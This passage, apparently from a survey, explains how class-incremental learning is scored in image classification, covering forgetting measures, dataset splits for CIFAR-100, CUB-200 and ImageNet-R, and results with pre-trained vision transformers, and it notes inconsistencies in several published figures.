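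More training can produce the same pattern in a single method. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a network on 20 tasks of rotated digits and varied the number of passes through each task's images. With one pass, the final average accuracy was 53% and backward transfer was −8 points. With five passes, they were 43% and −40 points. By the identity, learning accuracy rose from about 61% to 81%. The network learned each task better with longer training but also forgot more, so a paper that trains only briefly on each task can report less forgetting even if its method does nothing to prevent it. *Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning* (2021) uses five passes per task on CIFAR-100 to separate poor learning from forgetting.

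Low forgetting can accompany either good or poor learning. *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?* (2023) answers yes, because less forgetting went together with better transfer to new tasks on several benchmarks, including split CIFAR-100. The learning accuracy, reported next to the forgetting score, distinguishes the two cases. For example, the frozen transformer with a trained classification layer forgot little on ImageNet-R but had also learned little.

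### The weight of the early stages

Average incremental accuracy depends heavily on the first few tasks. The first stage tests only the classes of task 1, when the problem is easiest, yet it counts as much as the last stage, which tests every class. Images from task 1 also appear in every later stage, while images from the last task appear only once. The total weight of task j in the average is

(1/T) × (1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/T)

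With ten tasks, the accuracies on task 1 make up 29% of the score and the accuracy on task 10 makes up 1%.

If a network learns each of ten equal tasks perfectly but completely forgets the earlier ones, its accuracy on the classes seen so far is 100% after the first task, 50% after the second, 33.3% after the third, and so on down to 10%. Its average incremental accuracy is 29.3%, almost three times its final accuracy, even though the finished classifier recognizes only the classes from the last task.

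Average incremental accuracy can overstate how close a method comes to joint training. In *iCaRL*, the method averaged 68.6% on CIFAR-100 with two tasks of 50 classes, and joint training of the same network on all 100 classes also scored 68.6%. But one of the two accuracies in the method's average was measured after the first task, when the network had to choose among only 50 classes, while the joint training score was measured on all 100. Rebuffi and colleagues conclude that their method still falls short of joint training.

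Average incremental accuracy is useful for evaluating a system that has to work after every update, not just the last one, because it covers all the stages. The curve of accuracy across stages is better for this purpose because it shows where accuracy falls.

### What averages over tasks and classes leave out

Final average accuracy weights every task equally, whereas accuracy over all test images weights every image equally. The two agree on CIFAR-100 when tasks have equal numbers of classes, because every class has 100 test images. They differ when tasks have test sets of different sizes. If the three tasks in the example had 500, 250 and 250 test images, the finished classifier would get 200 + 155 + 215 = 570 of the 1,000 images right, or 57.0%, compared with a mean over tasks of 62.7%. This can happen even when tasks have equal numbers of classes, since some classes may have more test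 images than others. When tasks differ in their number of classes, Masana and colleagues weight the average accordingly.

The accuracy matrix records only the average accuracy on each task, which hides differences between the task's classes. *Defying Imbalanced Forgetting in Class Incremental Learning* (2024) found that old classes with similar accuracy just after learning could have very different accuracies after later tasks. The classes that lost the most accuracy tended to resemble the new ones. For example, if a network learns "man" and "dog" in one task and "woman" in the next, accuracy on "man" may fall sharply while accuracy on "dog" hardly changes.

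*Toward industrial use of continual learning* proposes reporting the accuracy of the worst class at each stage, so that a user knows every class does at least that well. The paper also summarizes this in a single number for the whole training sequence, which accounts for how much the accuracy varies. Worst-class accuracy is worth checking before deploying a classifier, although a score that depends on one class out of 100 is likely to be noisier than an average.

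### Lower accuracy without forgetting

A classifier can have a positive forgetting score even if it loses nothing it learned. Suppose a prototype classifier has frozen features and, for simplicity, each image's feature is a single number. After task 1, the prototypes are 0 for "bird" and 4 for "dog", so the classifier labels a dog photograph with the feature 5 as "dog". Task 2 adds a tiger prototype at 5.5. The photograph is now 0.5 from "tiger" and 1 from "dog", so the classifier labels it "tiger".

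The feature extractor and the dog prototype have not changed, and the classifier could still tell this dog from a bird. It misclassifies the photograph only because it now has one more incorrect class to choose from. New prototypes can turn a correct answer into a wrong one but never the reverse, so a(t,j) can only fall or stay the same as tasks arrive. Class order does not affect the finished classifier, but it does affect the forgetting measure, because the intermediate accuracies depend on which classes have already arrived.

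*New metrics for analyzing continual learners* (Michel, Chierchia and colleagues, 2023) shows that the forgetting measure can be above zero even for a classifier that guesses at random and never learns anything. On five tasks of two classes, this classifier's accuracy is 50% after the first task, then 25%, 16.7%, 12.5% and 10%, which gives a final forgetting measure of 16.04. The size of this effect depends on how the classes are split into tasks. For CIFAR-100 in ten tasks of ten classes, the same calculation gives only 2.1, so chance explains very little of the forgetting on that benchmark. A trained classifier may lose much more accuracy than a guesser when new classes arrive, because it has more correct answers to lose.

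Michel and colleagues propose rescaling the scores by a random guesser's performance. At each stage, they multiply the average accuracy by the proportion of all classes seen so far. A flat rescaled curve means the method's raw accuracy is falling at the same rate as the guesser's. With this rescaling, they found that one method, which trains only on a small balanced store of images, stopped accumulating knowledge after about 25 of 100 tasks on Tiny ImageNet. At the last stage, however, the multiplier is 1 for both accuracy and forgetting, so the final scores don't change and the guesser still has a forgetting measure of 16.04.

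Kim, Bae and colleagues measure forgetting by comparing the incremental model with a reference model trained on all the data. They take the test images of old classes that the reference model assigns to some old class, and count how many the incremental model assigns to a new class. If the reference model also mistakes a dog from an old class for a tiger from a new class, the image doesn't count as forgotten. This excludes confusion that no training method could easily avoid. The measure also misses some forgetting, because it doesn't count cases where the network starts mistaking one old class for another, such as dogs for birds.

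Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021), in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, keep the difficulty constant instead. To find out whether a network has forgotten the first k tasks, they test it on those tasks and allow it to answer only with their classes. After the tiger–fish task, for example, they would show the network birds and dogs and ignore its scores for "tiger" and "fish". Cumulative forgetting is the drop from the best accuracy on this fixed problem to the accuracy now. They measured it for a replay method on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks:

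| Exemplars per class | Forgetting measure | Cumulative forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 69.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 56.0 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 28.8 | 0.4 |

Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues conclude that forgetting is not the main cause of low accuracy in class-incremental learning. With 20 exemplars per class, their method ended at 40.55% accuracy, compared with 66.8% when it could store every image, but its accuracy on each fixed set of classes hardly fell. They suggest that the network learned weaker features because the tasks contributed too little to one another.

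The table is good evidence that the standard measure mostly reflects the growing number of classes, at least for this replay method, but it is weaker evidence that forgetting is rare. The problem made up of the first five tasks, for example, exists only from stage 5 onwards. By then the network may already have forgotten much of task 1, which lowers the baseline for measuring later drops. The experiment also doesn't cover training without exemplars, where bias towards new classes is much stronger.

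Masana and colleagues similarly note that the standard forgetting measure was designed for task-incremental learning, where old tasks don't get harder as new ones arrive. They use average accuracy as their main score instead.

### A fine-tuning result that cannot be right

The definitions also limit which scores can occur together. Let m_j be the best accuracy on task j before the last stage. By the definition of the forgetting measure, the final accuracies on the old tasks add up to

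Σ_{j<T} a(T,j) = Σ_{j<T} m_j − (T − 1)F

With accuracies written as fractions, no m_j can exceed 1, so the right-hand side is at most (T − 1)(1 − F). The last task adds at most 1. Dividing by T gives an upper limit on final average accuracy:

A ≤ [1 + (T − 1)(1 − F)] / T

In the worked example, F = 0.38 and T = 3, so A can be at most 74.7%. The actual value is 62.7%.

*DualPrompt* (Wang et al.) reports in its main results that sequential fine-tuning, a widely used baseline, has an average accuracy of 33.61% and forgetting of 86.87 points on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. With that much forgetting, average accuracy can be at most (1 + 9 × 0.1313)/10 = 21.8%, almost 12 points below the reported figure. For both numbers to be right, the network's best accuracies on the ten tasks would have to average 33.61 + 0.9 × 86.87 = 111.8%.

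The appendix of *DualPrompt* defines the two scores as above, so a different definition can't explain the mismatch. Variation between runs can't explain it either, because the limit holds for every run and therefore for the averages over runs. On CIFAR-100, unequal test sets don't explain it. At least one of the two numbers must be wrong, or must measure something other than what the paper defines.

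*Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning*, an earlier paper from nearly the same team as *DualPrompt*, contains the same mistake. Its accuracy and forgetting are identical, as are their standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.20. All the other pairs of accuracy and forgetting in the two papers' main class-incremental results are within the limit. For example, fine-tuning on ImageNet-R has forgetting of 63.80, which limits its accuracy to 42.6%, and it scores 28.87%.

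The replay methods in the same CIFAR-100 comparison suggest what the correct numbers might be. Their final accuracy and forgetting together imply best accuracies that average between 96.9% and 98.2%. If fine-tuning learned each new task equally well, forgetting of 86.87 would imply a final accuracy of about 19%, while a final accuracy of 33.61% would imply forgetting of about 71. The published numbers alone don't show whether the accuracy or the forgetting figure is wrong.

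At least one later paper, *Convolutional Prompting meets Language Models for Continual Learning* (2024), reran the baseline. It reports three results for sequential fine-tuning of a pre-trained vision transformer, with accuracies from 8.75% to 21.82% and forgetting from 76.26 to 82.21. In each result, accuracy and forgetting add up to less than 100, so it satisfies the limit for any number of tasks.

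Pre-training alone fails to prevent forgetting whether the true accuracy is 19% or 33.61%, since both are far below the 90.85% that the same model reached with joint training. The inconsistency between the two figures still affects measurements of a method's improvement over fine-tuning, because the baseline may be about 14 points too high.

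## The three datasets and their standard splits

To fill in an accuracy matrix, researchers need a labelled image dataset and a rule for splitting its classes into tasks. They mostly use CIFAR-100, CUB-200 and ImageNet-R, which others made for different purposes. The splitting rules came later, and research teams don't all use the same ones.

| | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
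| Classes | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Images | 60,000 | 11,788 | 30,000 |
| Average images per class | 600 | 59 | 150 |
| Image size in pixels | 32 × 32 | about 467 × 386 | varies |
| Official training and test sets | 50,000 and 10,000 | 5,994 and 5,794 | none |

### CIFAR-100

Alex Krizhevsky described CIFAR-100 in a 2009 technical report at the University of Toronto. He and his colleagues reliably labelled images from a huge collection of tiny web pictures so they could test how well a network recognizes objects after learning from unlabelled pictures.

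The 100 classes of CIFAR-100 form 20 superclasses of five. The superclass "trees", for example, consists of maple, oak, palm, pine and willow. The usual class-incremental split shuffles all 100 classes regardless of superclass, so the five trees may end up in five different tasks.

Each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images and 100 test images. An image has only 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), which makes training fast. Rebuffi and colleagues could therefore run their experiments ten times, each time with a different class order, and report the mean and standard deviation. They trained on 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 classes at a time, which gives 50, 20, 10, 5 or 2 tasks.

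Their protocol reuses the same test images after every task. They argued that this can't cause overfitting because the algorithms never see the test results, but researchers do see them and may choose a learning rate or other setting that happens to suit the test images. Some later teams guarded against this. In *DER*, for instance, Yan, Xie and He (2021) tuned their settings on held-out training images.

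The protocol also limits a method to 2,000 stored images, but it sets no fixed limit on the size of the network. DER, the method of Yan and colleagues, freezes its old feature extractors and adds a new one for each task, so it has ten networks after ten tasks. Zhou and colleagues calculated that one copy of the 32-layer network most papers use on CIFAR-100 has 463,504 weights of four bytes each and takes as much memory as 603 CIFAR-100 images. Under the 2,000-image limit, DER beat iCaRL by 9.07 points in final accuracy with ten tasks. When they let iCaRL store 7,431 images, so that both methods used the same amount of memory, the gap shrank to 1.74 points.

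### CUB-200

Catherine Wah and colleagues released the current version of CUB-200, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, in 2011. They made it for research on fine-grained recognition, the task of telling apart categories that look alike. Two of its species may differ only in a patch of colour on the head or wing. The dataset also marks the position of body parts in each photograph, but class-incremental benchmarks use only the species labels.

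The official CUB-200 split has about 30 training and 29 test photographs per species, whereas CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. In *Two-Way Is Better Than One*, Xu and Krawczyk (2026) trained their network from scratch on CIFAR-100 and two subsets of ImageNet, but on CUB-200 they started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet. Thirty photographs per species are probably too few to train a good feature extractor from scratch.

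This may explain why CUB-200 took years to become a standard class-incremental benchmark. Incremental versions existed by 2018, when Chaudhry and colleagues split the dataset into 20 tasks of ten species in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*. But their network received a task description with each image, so the problem was task-incremental. Zhou and colleagues note in their survey that some works use CUB-200, but they ran their own experiments on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet because these were the most widely adopted. Papers that start from pre-trained models now routinely include CUB-200.

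CUB-200 is also small enough that storing a fixed number of exemplars per class can keep a large share of its training data. *MILES* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on six datasets and lets the replay methods store 20 images per class on five of them. That amounts to 2,000 of 50,000 training images (4%) on CIFAR-100, 4,000 of 24,000 (17%) on ImageNet-R, and 4,000 of the 9,430 in the paper's training set (42%) on CUB-200. Replay under this rule is therefore much closer to joint training on CUB-200 than on CIFAR-100.

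### ImageNet-R

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published ImageNet-R (the "R" stands for renditions) in 2020 to test whether classifiers trained on photographs still recognize objects in other forms, such as cartoons, graffiti or origami. Its 30,000 images cover 200 of the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes, and some classes have many more images than others. Jiang and colleagues give an average image size of 443 × 427 pixels, but they list the same size for another dataset, ImageNet-A, so one of the two entries is probably a copying error.

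ImageNet-R was only a test set, so it has to be split before anyone can train on it. In 2022, Wang and colleagues introduced Split ImageNet-R together with their method DualPrompt. They divided the classes at random into ten tasks of 20, and split the images into 24,000 for training and 6,000 for testing. They also set aside a fifth of the training images to choose where in the network to attach their prompts. Because class sizes are uneven, the tasks can have different numbers of images.

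DualPrompt gives three reasons for introducing Split ImageNet-R. One is that its classes contain several styles, which is closer to real problems. This is the weakest of the three, because applications such as self-driving cars and medical imaging rarely involve styles like origami, although the variety does make the classes harder to learn.

Another reason was that images within a class vary so much that a small store of exemplars can't represent them, which should encourage methods that don't store old images. Their results support this to some extent. Plain replay with 5,000 stored images was 8.3 points below joint training on CIFAR-100 and 14.0 points below it on ImageNet-R, even though 5,000 images are 10% of the CIFAR-100 training set and 21% of the ImageNet-R training set. The comparison doesn't show that variety is the cause, because ImageNet-R also has twice as many classes and far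 fewer images of each.

With 5,000 stored images, the replay methods on ImageNet-R scored between 64.63% and 66.73%, while GDumb, a baseline that trains only on the stored images, scored 65.90%. At that size, replay methods gained almost nothing from learning the tasks one by one. With 1,000 stored images, GDumb fell to 38.32% while plain replay reached 55.13%, so a smaller store shows the difference between them much more clearly.

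Their remaining reason was that a model pre-trained on ImageNet already knows the classes in the other standard class-incremental benchmarks of the time, which split ImageNet itself into tasks of 10 or 100 classes. Zhou and colleagues left a pre-trained method out of their ImageNet experiments for this reason, calling such a test meaningless. ImageNet-R allows a fairer test because its images are new to the model, although it reuses ImageNet class names.

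### How to build a split

Suppose a dataset has six classes: bird, dog, tiger, fish, monkey and sheep. A researcher who wants three equal tasks would proceed as follows:

1. Number the classes from 0 to 5, usually in the order in which the dataset lists them.
2. Shuffle the numbers. The result might be 4, 1, 5, 0, 3, 2, which stands for monkey, dog, sheep, bird, fish, tiger.
3. Cut the shuffled list into equal pieces. Task 1 is then monkey and dog, task 2 is sheep and bird, and task 3 is fish and tiger.
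4. Train the network on the tasks in this order, testing it after each one on all the classes seen so far.

The shuffle uses a random number generator, which produces the same sequence every time it starts from the same number, called the seed. Many papers use the seed 1993. Zhou and colleagues use it with Python's NumPy library and credit the choice to the iCaRL protocol. The iCaRL paper specifies a fixed random order but no seed, so the number probably comes from its team's released code.

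Teams that share a seed can train on the same tasks in the same order, but only if they also use the same shuffling function and number the classes the same way beforehand. If one team lists the bird species alphabetically and another lists them by family, seed 1993 will give them different tasks. A method's score can also depend on the class order, and a seed selects only one of an enormous number of possible orders.

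### Base-0, Base-50 and the number of tasks

Zhou and colleagues describe splits with the shorthand "Base-m, Inc-n", where m is the number of classes in the first task and n the number in each later task. Base-50 Inc-10 on CIFAR-100 starts with 50 classes and then adds ten at a time, which makes six tasks. The exception is Base-0, which means that the first task has n classes like all the others, so Base-0 Inc-10 on CIFAR-100 has ten tasks of ten classes. For a dataset with C classes, the number of tasks is C/n with Base-0, and 1 + (C − m)/n otherwise.

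The most common splits have 5, 10, 20 or 50 equal tasks. The table shows the training data for each split, based on the official training set for CUB-200 and Wang and colleagues' 24,000 training images for ImageNet-R. The last column shows the proportion of class pairs that share a task and so appear together in training.

| Dataset | Tasks | Classes per task | Average training images per task | Pairs that share a task |
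|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 20 | 10,000 | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 10 | 5,000 | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 5 | 2,500 | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 2 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| CUB-200 | 10 | 20 | 599 | 9.5% |
| CUB-200 | 20 | 10 | 300 | 4.5% |
| CUB-200 | 50 | 4 | 120 | 1.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 10 | 20 | 2,400 | 9.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 50 | 4 | 480 | 1.5% |

More tasks usually mean lower scores. In the experiments of Yan and colleagues on CIFAR-100, the average incremental accuracy of iCaRL fell from 71.14% with 5 tasks to 65.27% with 10, 61.20% with 20 and 56.08% with 50. This also happens with pre-trained models. When Jiang and colleagues increased the number of tasks from 10 to 50, the average incremental accuracy of DualPrompt fell from 88.44% to 73.66% on CIFAR-100, from 84.39% to 78.06% on CUB-200 and from 71.39% to 55.54% on ImageNet-R. A paper that reports only "Split ImageNet-R" therefore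 omits the number of tasks, which changed DualPrompt's score by about 16 points.

In Base-50, a system learns half of the classes together before any new ones arrive. This split can reverse the ranking of methods. The table compares two methods from Yan and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100. WA trains the network normally and then rescales the weights of new classes to match those of old ones. PODNet uses distillation to limit how much the network's internal features change.

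| Split | Tasks | WA | PODNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-0 Inc-10 | 10 | 69.46 | 58.03 |
| Base-0 Inc-5 | 20 | 67.33 | 53.97 |
| Base-50 Inc-10 | 6 | 64.01 | 67.25 |
| Base-50 Inc-5 | 11 | 57.86 | 64.04 |

WA beats PODNet by more than 11 points when all tasks have the same number of classes, but PODNet beats WA by 3 to 6 points when the first task has 50 classes. Zhou and colleagues observe that starting with half of the classes favors stable methods, because old classes make up most of the test set. PODNet preserves features well, which probably helps most when the first task has already produced good features.

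The two kinds of split also have different exemplar rules. With Base-0, Yan and colleagues let each method store 2,000 images in total, which is 40 per class after 50 classes and 20 per class after all 100. With Base-50, they allowed 20 per class throughout.

*DER* counts the first task as a step with Base-0 but not with Base-50, so "10 steps" means ten tasks in the first setting and eleven in the second.

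### The same names for different divisions

A split decides which classes belong to each task. A separate decision is which images of each class the network trains on and which ones test it. For CIFAR-100, papers follow the official division. For CUB-200 and ImageNet-R, three papers from 2026 use these numbers of training and test images:

| Paper | CUB-200 | Per species | ImageNet-R | Per class |
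|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Krawczyk | 5,994 and 5,794 | 30 and 29 | not used | |
| Jiang and colleagues | 9,430 and 2,358 | 47 and 12 | 24,000 and 6,000 | 120 and 30 |
| Yao and colleagues | 10,610 and 1,178 | 53 and 6 | 27,000 and 3,000 | 135 and 15 |

Xu and Krawczyk use the official split of CUB-200. The other two teams pooled the photographs and split them again, roughly 80:20 and 90:10. ImageNet-R has no official split, so neither version of it is wrong, but they are different benchmarks.

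The 90:10 split of CUB-200 makes the problem easier than the official split because it has 77% more training photographs, which matters a lot when each species has so few. It also leaves about six test photographs per species, so one mistake changes the accuracy on that species by about 17 points.

Small test sets make the overall score less certain too. If a classifier's true accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on n test images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At an accuracy of 85%, the 95% margin of error on CUB-200 is about 0.9 points with 5,794 test images, 1.4 points with 2,358 and 2.0 points with 1,178. The margin of error for the difference between two methods is often smaller, because both are tested on the same images and tend to make many of the same mistakes.

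Some of the differences that papers report are tiny. In a ten-task comparison on CUB-200, Jiang and colleagues found that their own method, MILES, finished 4.57 points below joint training and another method, SAFE, finished 4.73 points below. The 0.16-point difference corresponds to about four photographs out of 2,358.

Jiang and colleagues call this distance from joint training the "forgetting rate", although it isn't the usual forgetting measure. Subtracting it from their joint training score gives their final accuracies, which the table compares with other teams' results for DualPrompt and for L2P, the earlier method from *Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning*. All figures are final accuracies with ten tasks.

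| Dataset | Method | Wang and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | L2P | 83.86 | 79.19 | 83.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | DualPrompt | 86.51 | 83.54 | 81.48 |
| ImageNet-R | L2P | 61.57 | 59.78 | 71.26 |
| ImageNet-R | DualPrompt | 68.13 | 66.50 | 68.22 |
| CUB-200 | L2P | – | 74.51 | 65.18 |
| CUB-200 | DualPrompt | – | 73.45 | 68.00 |

On ImageNet-R, DualPrompt beats L2P by almost seven points in the two papers that test on 6,000 images, but L2P beats DualPrompt by three points in the paper that tests on 3,000. The split may not be the cause, because the same reversal occurs on CIFAR-100, where the papers use the same training and test images. On CUB-200, Yao and colleagues trained on 12.5% more photographs than Jiang and colleagues and still got lower scores for both methods. Differences in training settings must therefore matter at least as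 much as the split, and the class order or the pre-trained weights may also differ. Measuring the effect of the split alone would require running the same code on both versions.

The gap is far larger when the networks also differ. FeCAM is a method that classifies images using the mean and spread of each class's features. On a benchmark that both papers describe as CUB-200 in ten tasks, Jiang and colleagues reported a final accuracy of 86.4% for FeCAM with a large vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the full version of ImageNet, and Xu and Krawczyk reported 40.2% with the much smaller ResNet-18.

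Scores on CUB-200 or ImageNet-R are not comparable across papers that divide the images differently. A method that scores 85% in one such paper is not necessarily better than a method that scores 80% in another. Comparisons within one paper are still valid if it tests every method on the same images.

Two teams can each choose 6,000 ImageNet-R test images at random and end up with mostly different ones, so they need to share the file list as well as the totals. The problem is worse for anyone who tests a downloaded model. If the model was trained on a random 27,000 of the 30,000 images, about 5,400 of the 6,000 test images in another team's split will have been in its training set.

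Copying a baseline from an earlier paper carries similar risks even when the dataset and the number of tasks match. In a comparison on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Xu and Krawczyk copied the 51.4% final accuracy of a method called LDC from its original paper. When they ran the public LDC code under their own protocol, it scored 41.7%. Their own method scored 52.7%, about one point above the copied figure and eleven points above the rerun.

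## What the scores show once models are pre-trained

The standard network for CIFAR-100 used to have under half a million weights and start training from random values. Most recent papers use ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with about 86 million weights, pre-trained on ImageNet. Researchers still split the datasets into the same tasks and report the same averages, but the scores now depend partly on what the network learned in pre-training.

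Pre-training helps a lot. In *iCaRL*, a small network trained jointly on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images reached 68.6% accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained a pre-trained ViT-B/16 on only 1,000 of those images, ten per class, and reached 67.14%. *Revisiting Class-Incremental Learning with Pre-Trained Models* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2023) compares training from scratch to raising an infant to college age, and starting from a pre-trained model to teaching an experienced adult the same things.

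Pre-training also changed which methods score best. According to *CODA-Prompt* (Smith, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022), methods that store no old images used to trail replay by wide margins, but methods that train prompts for a pre-trained transformer can beat the best replay methods.

### The results of 2022

Wang and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R, each split into ten tasks, and started every method from the same pre-trained ViT-B/16. The table gives final average accuracy in per cent.

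| Method | Stored images | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | all | 90.85 | 79.13 |
| DualPrompt | 0 | 86.51 | 68.13 |
| L2P | 0 | 83.86 | 61.57 |
| Best of four replay methods | 5,000 | 83.94 | 66.73 |
| GDumb | 5,000 | 81.67 | 65.90 |
| Best of four replay methods | 1,000 | 72.15 | 55.47 |
| GDumb | 1,000 | 67.14 | 38.32 |

On CIFAR-100 with 5,000 stored images, GDumb, which trains only on those images, came within 2.3 points of the best replay method. As on ImageNet-R, replay therefore adds little to training on the stored images alone when the store is large. Even with 1,000 images, GDumb beat two of the four replay methods on CIFAR-100. A replay method can thus score above 80% on CIFAR-100 without keeping anything from earlier tasks except the stored images.

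DualPrompt beat all of these methods without storing any images, and finished 4.34 points below joint training on CIFAR-100 and 11.00 points below it on ImageNet-R. Its lead over older methods is harder to interpret because most of them used smaller convolutional networks, so Wang and colleagues also measured how far each method fell short of its own network's score under joint training. On CIFAR-100, Yan and colleagues' DER, which adds a feature extractor for every task, scored 74.64% with a ResNet-18 that reached 80.41% under joint training. DualPrompt scored 11.87 points higher than DER, but 10.44 of those points are the difference between the two networks under joint training, which leaves 1.43 points attributable to the methods.

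The comparison between DER and DualPrompt is inexact. Wang and colleagues copied DER's score from its original paper, where the main scores are averages over all stages, so DER's final accuracy was probably lower than the copied score. DER also stored 2,000 images, while DualPrompt stored none.

Wang and colleagues argue that a stronger network is not enough by itself. They gave DER a much larger ResNet-152, pre-trained on ImageNet, and it scored only 71.01%, while the same network reached 88.54% under joint training. Familiar methods such as elastic weight consolidation also forgot a great deal when they started from the pre-trained transformer. These results show that a method can perform poorly even with a good network, but they don't show how much a learner needs to do to use one well.

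### A classifier that only takes averages

Janson, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning*, tested a prototype classifier on top of the same transformer. The transformer stays frozen throughout, so the classifier learns only the average feature vector of each new class in a task.

On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, this baseline scored 83.70%, almost the same as L2P (83.83% in their table) and 2.8 points below DualPrompt. On ImageNet-R it scored 55.56%, which is 6.0 points below L2P and 12.6 below DualPrompt. So the trained prompts added little on CIFAR-100 but much more on ImageNet-R, whose drawings and sculptures look less like the photographs in ImageNet.

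The choice of classifier matters enormously here. Janson and colleagues also list a version that trains an ordinary classification layer on the same frozen features, and it scored 17.72% on CIFAR-100. The 66-point difference comes entirely from replacing trained class weights, which become biased towards recent classes, with averages that never change. (Their score for this version on ImageNet-R, 39.49%, is identical to the one they give for another benchmark and is probably a copying error. Wang and colleagues measured 27.01%.)

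Zhou, Cai and colleagues call essentially the same baseline SimpleCIL. On VTAB, a varied collection of image datasets, it beat both L2P and DualPrompt by about five points. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, sequential fine-tuning did better than SimpleCIL on the new classes, because the network could adapt to them, but worse on the old ones.

Their method, APER, is meant to combine the two. It adapts the transformer to the first task only and joins the adapted network's features to the original ones. It then freezes both networks and classifies images using each class's average features. The benefit depends on what the first task contains. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet-R, APER's final accuracy was 67.32% when the first task had 20 classes and 61.12% when it had four.

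In *Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse*, Yi, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran SimpleCIL and six more complex methods on all three datasets, using a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes (ImageNet-1K). DualPrompt and CODA-Prompt train prompts, while EASE, SEMA and CL-LoRA train other small additions to the transformer. The table shows final accuracy. The two rows marked "with averages" use a method's trained prompts but replace its classification layer with class averages.

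| Method | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | CUB-200, 20 tasks | ImageNet-R, 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCIL | 76.21 | 80.49 | 61.35 |
| DualPrompt | 81.96 | 70.70 | 58.67 |
| DualPrompt, with averages | 81.19 | 76.80 | 67.50 |
| CODA-Prompt | 86.96 | 69.97 | 60.33 |
| CODA-Prompt, with averages | 86.21 | 84.18 | 68.68 |
| APER | 85.80 | 85.11 | 66.70 |
| EASE | 87.25 | 81.21 | 72.08 |
| SEMA | 86.04 | 65.56 | 66.63 |
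| CL-LoRA | 87.99 | 74.47 | 73.25 |

All six methods beat SimpleCIL, a classifier that involves no further training, by 6 to 12 points on CIFAR-100. On CUB-200, four of the six scored below it, SEMA by 15 points. Without the SimpleCIL score for comparison, those four methods' CUB-200 results could be mistaken for evidence that they reduced forgetting.

The rows with averages give a better idea of what the training contributed, because they use the same kind of classifier as SimpleCIL and differ from it only in the features. CODA-Prompt's features are 10.0 points better than the frozen ones on CIFAR-100, 3.7 points better on CUB-200 and 7.3 points better on ImageNet-R. DualPrompt's are better on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R but 3.7 points worse on CUB-200. CODA-Prompt's low score on CUB-200 was therefore mostly the fault of its classification layer. (One table in the paper labels the 69.97% as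 the score with averages. This is presumably a slip, since the main results give it as the score of the original layer.)

Frozen features do well with smaller networks too. *Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?* (2025) compares class averages on the features of a pre-trained ResNet-18 with DSDM, a continual-learning method. The averages scored slightly higher on CIFAR-10 (77.20% against 76.0%) and much higher on CORe50, a dataset of household objects, but lower on CIFAR-100. The paper also constructs a case in which the extracted features make correct classification impossible, which shows that a fixed feature extractor gives up some generality.

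### Scores in 2026

Three papers from 2026 report results on all three datasets in ten tasks, together with joint training of the same network. All of them use ViT-B/16, and their methods differ considerably:

- Rao, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Analytic Classifiers with Associative Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning*, fine-tune the whole transformer with a very small learning rate and use distillation to limit changes in its features. They keep the mean and spread of each class's features, and update them as the network changes. To do this, they feed 1,024 unlabelled ImageNet images to the network before and after each task, and shift each old class's statistics in the way that the most similar of these images moved.
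- MILES, the method of Jiang and colleagues, freezes the transformer and adds small trainable modules for each task. It then classifies by distance to the class averages.
- Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Prompt for Continual Learning*, freeze the transformer too, and sample its prompts from probability distributions that they learn.

The table gives final accuracy, with the shortfall from joint training in brackets. For Jiang and colleagues, final accuracy is again calculated by subtracting the shortfall from the joint training score.

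| Paper | Pre-training | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | ImageNet-21K | 90.91 (2.65) | 87.22 (1.21) | 80.14 (3.27) |
| Jiang and colleagues | ImageNet-21K | 89.82 (3.12) | 88.96 (4.57) | 78.63 (5.87) |
| Park and colleagues | ImageNet-1K; 21K for CUB-200 | 89.38 (2.00) | 87.52 (0.89) | 80.23 (1.83) |

Since 2022, the gap between the best methods and joint training on ImageNet-R has shrunk from 11 points to between 2 and 6. On CIFAR-100, most of the progress came earlier, and the gap is now only 2 to 3 points. The gap would disappear if it were measured with average incremental accuracy. For example, MILES averages 93.93% over the stages on CIFAR-100, about a point above its joint training score of 92.94%.

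The shortfall is only as reliable as the joint training score. Rao and colleagues measured 88.43% for joint training on CUB-200, Park and colleagues 88.41%, and Jiang and colleagues 93.53%. Jiang and colleagues used a larger training set, which may explain part of this difference. MILES therefore has both the highest accuracy of the three methods on CUB-200 and the largest shortfall.

In the results that Rao and colleagues compiled for CUB-200, the methods TSVD (89.23%) and HiDe-LoRA (88.76%) both scored higher than joint training (88.43%). Adjusting 86 million weights on a few thousand bird photographs evidently doesn't give the best results, so a small gap to joint training on CUB-200 is weak evidence that a method has nearly solved the problem.

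### What is left to learn

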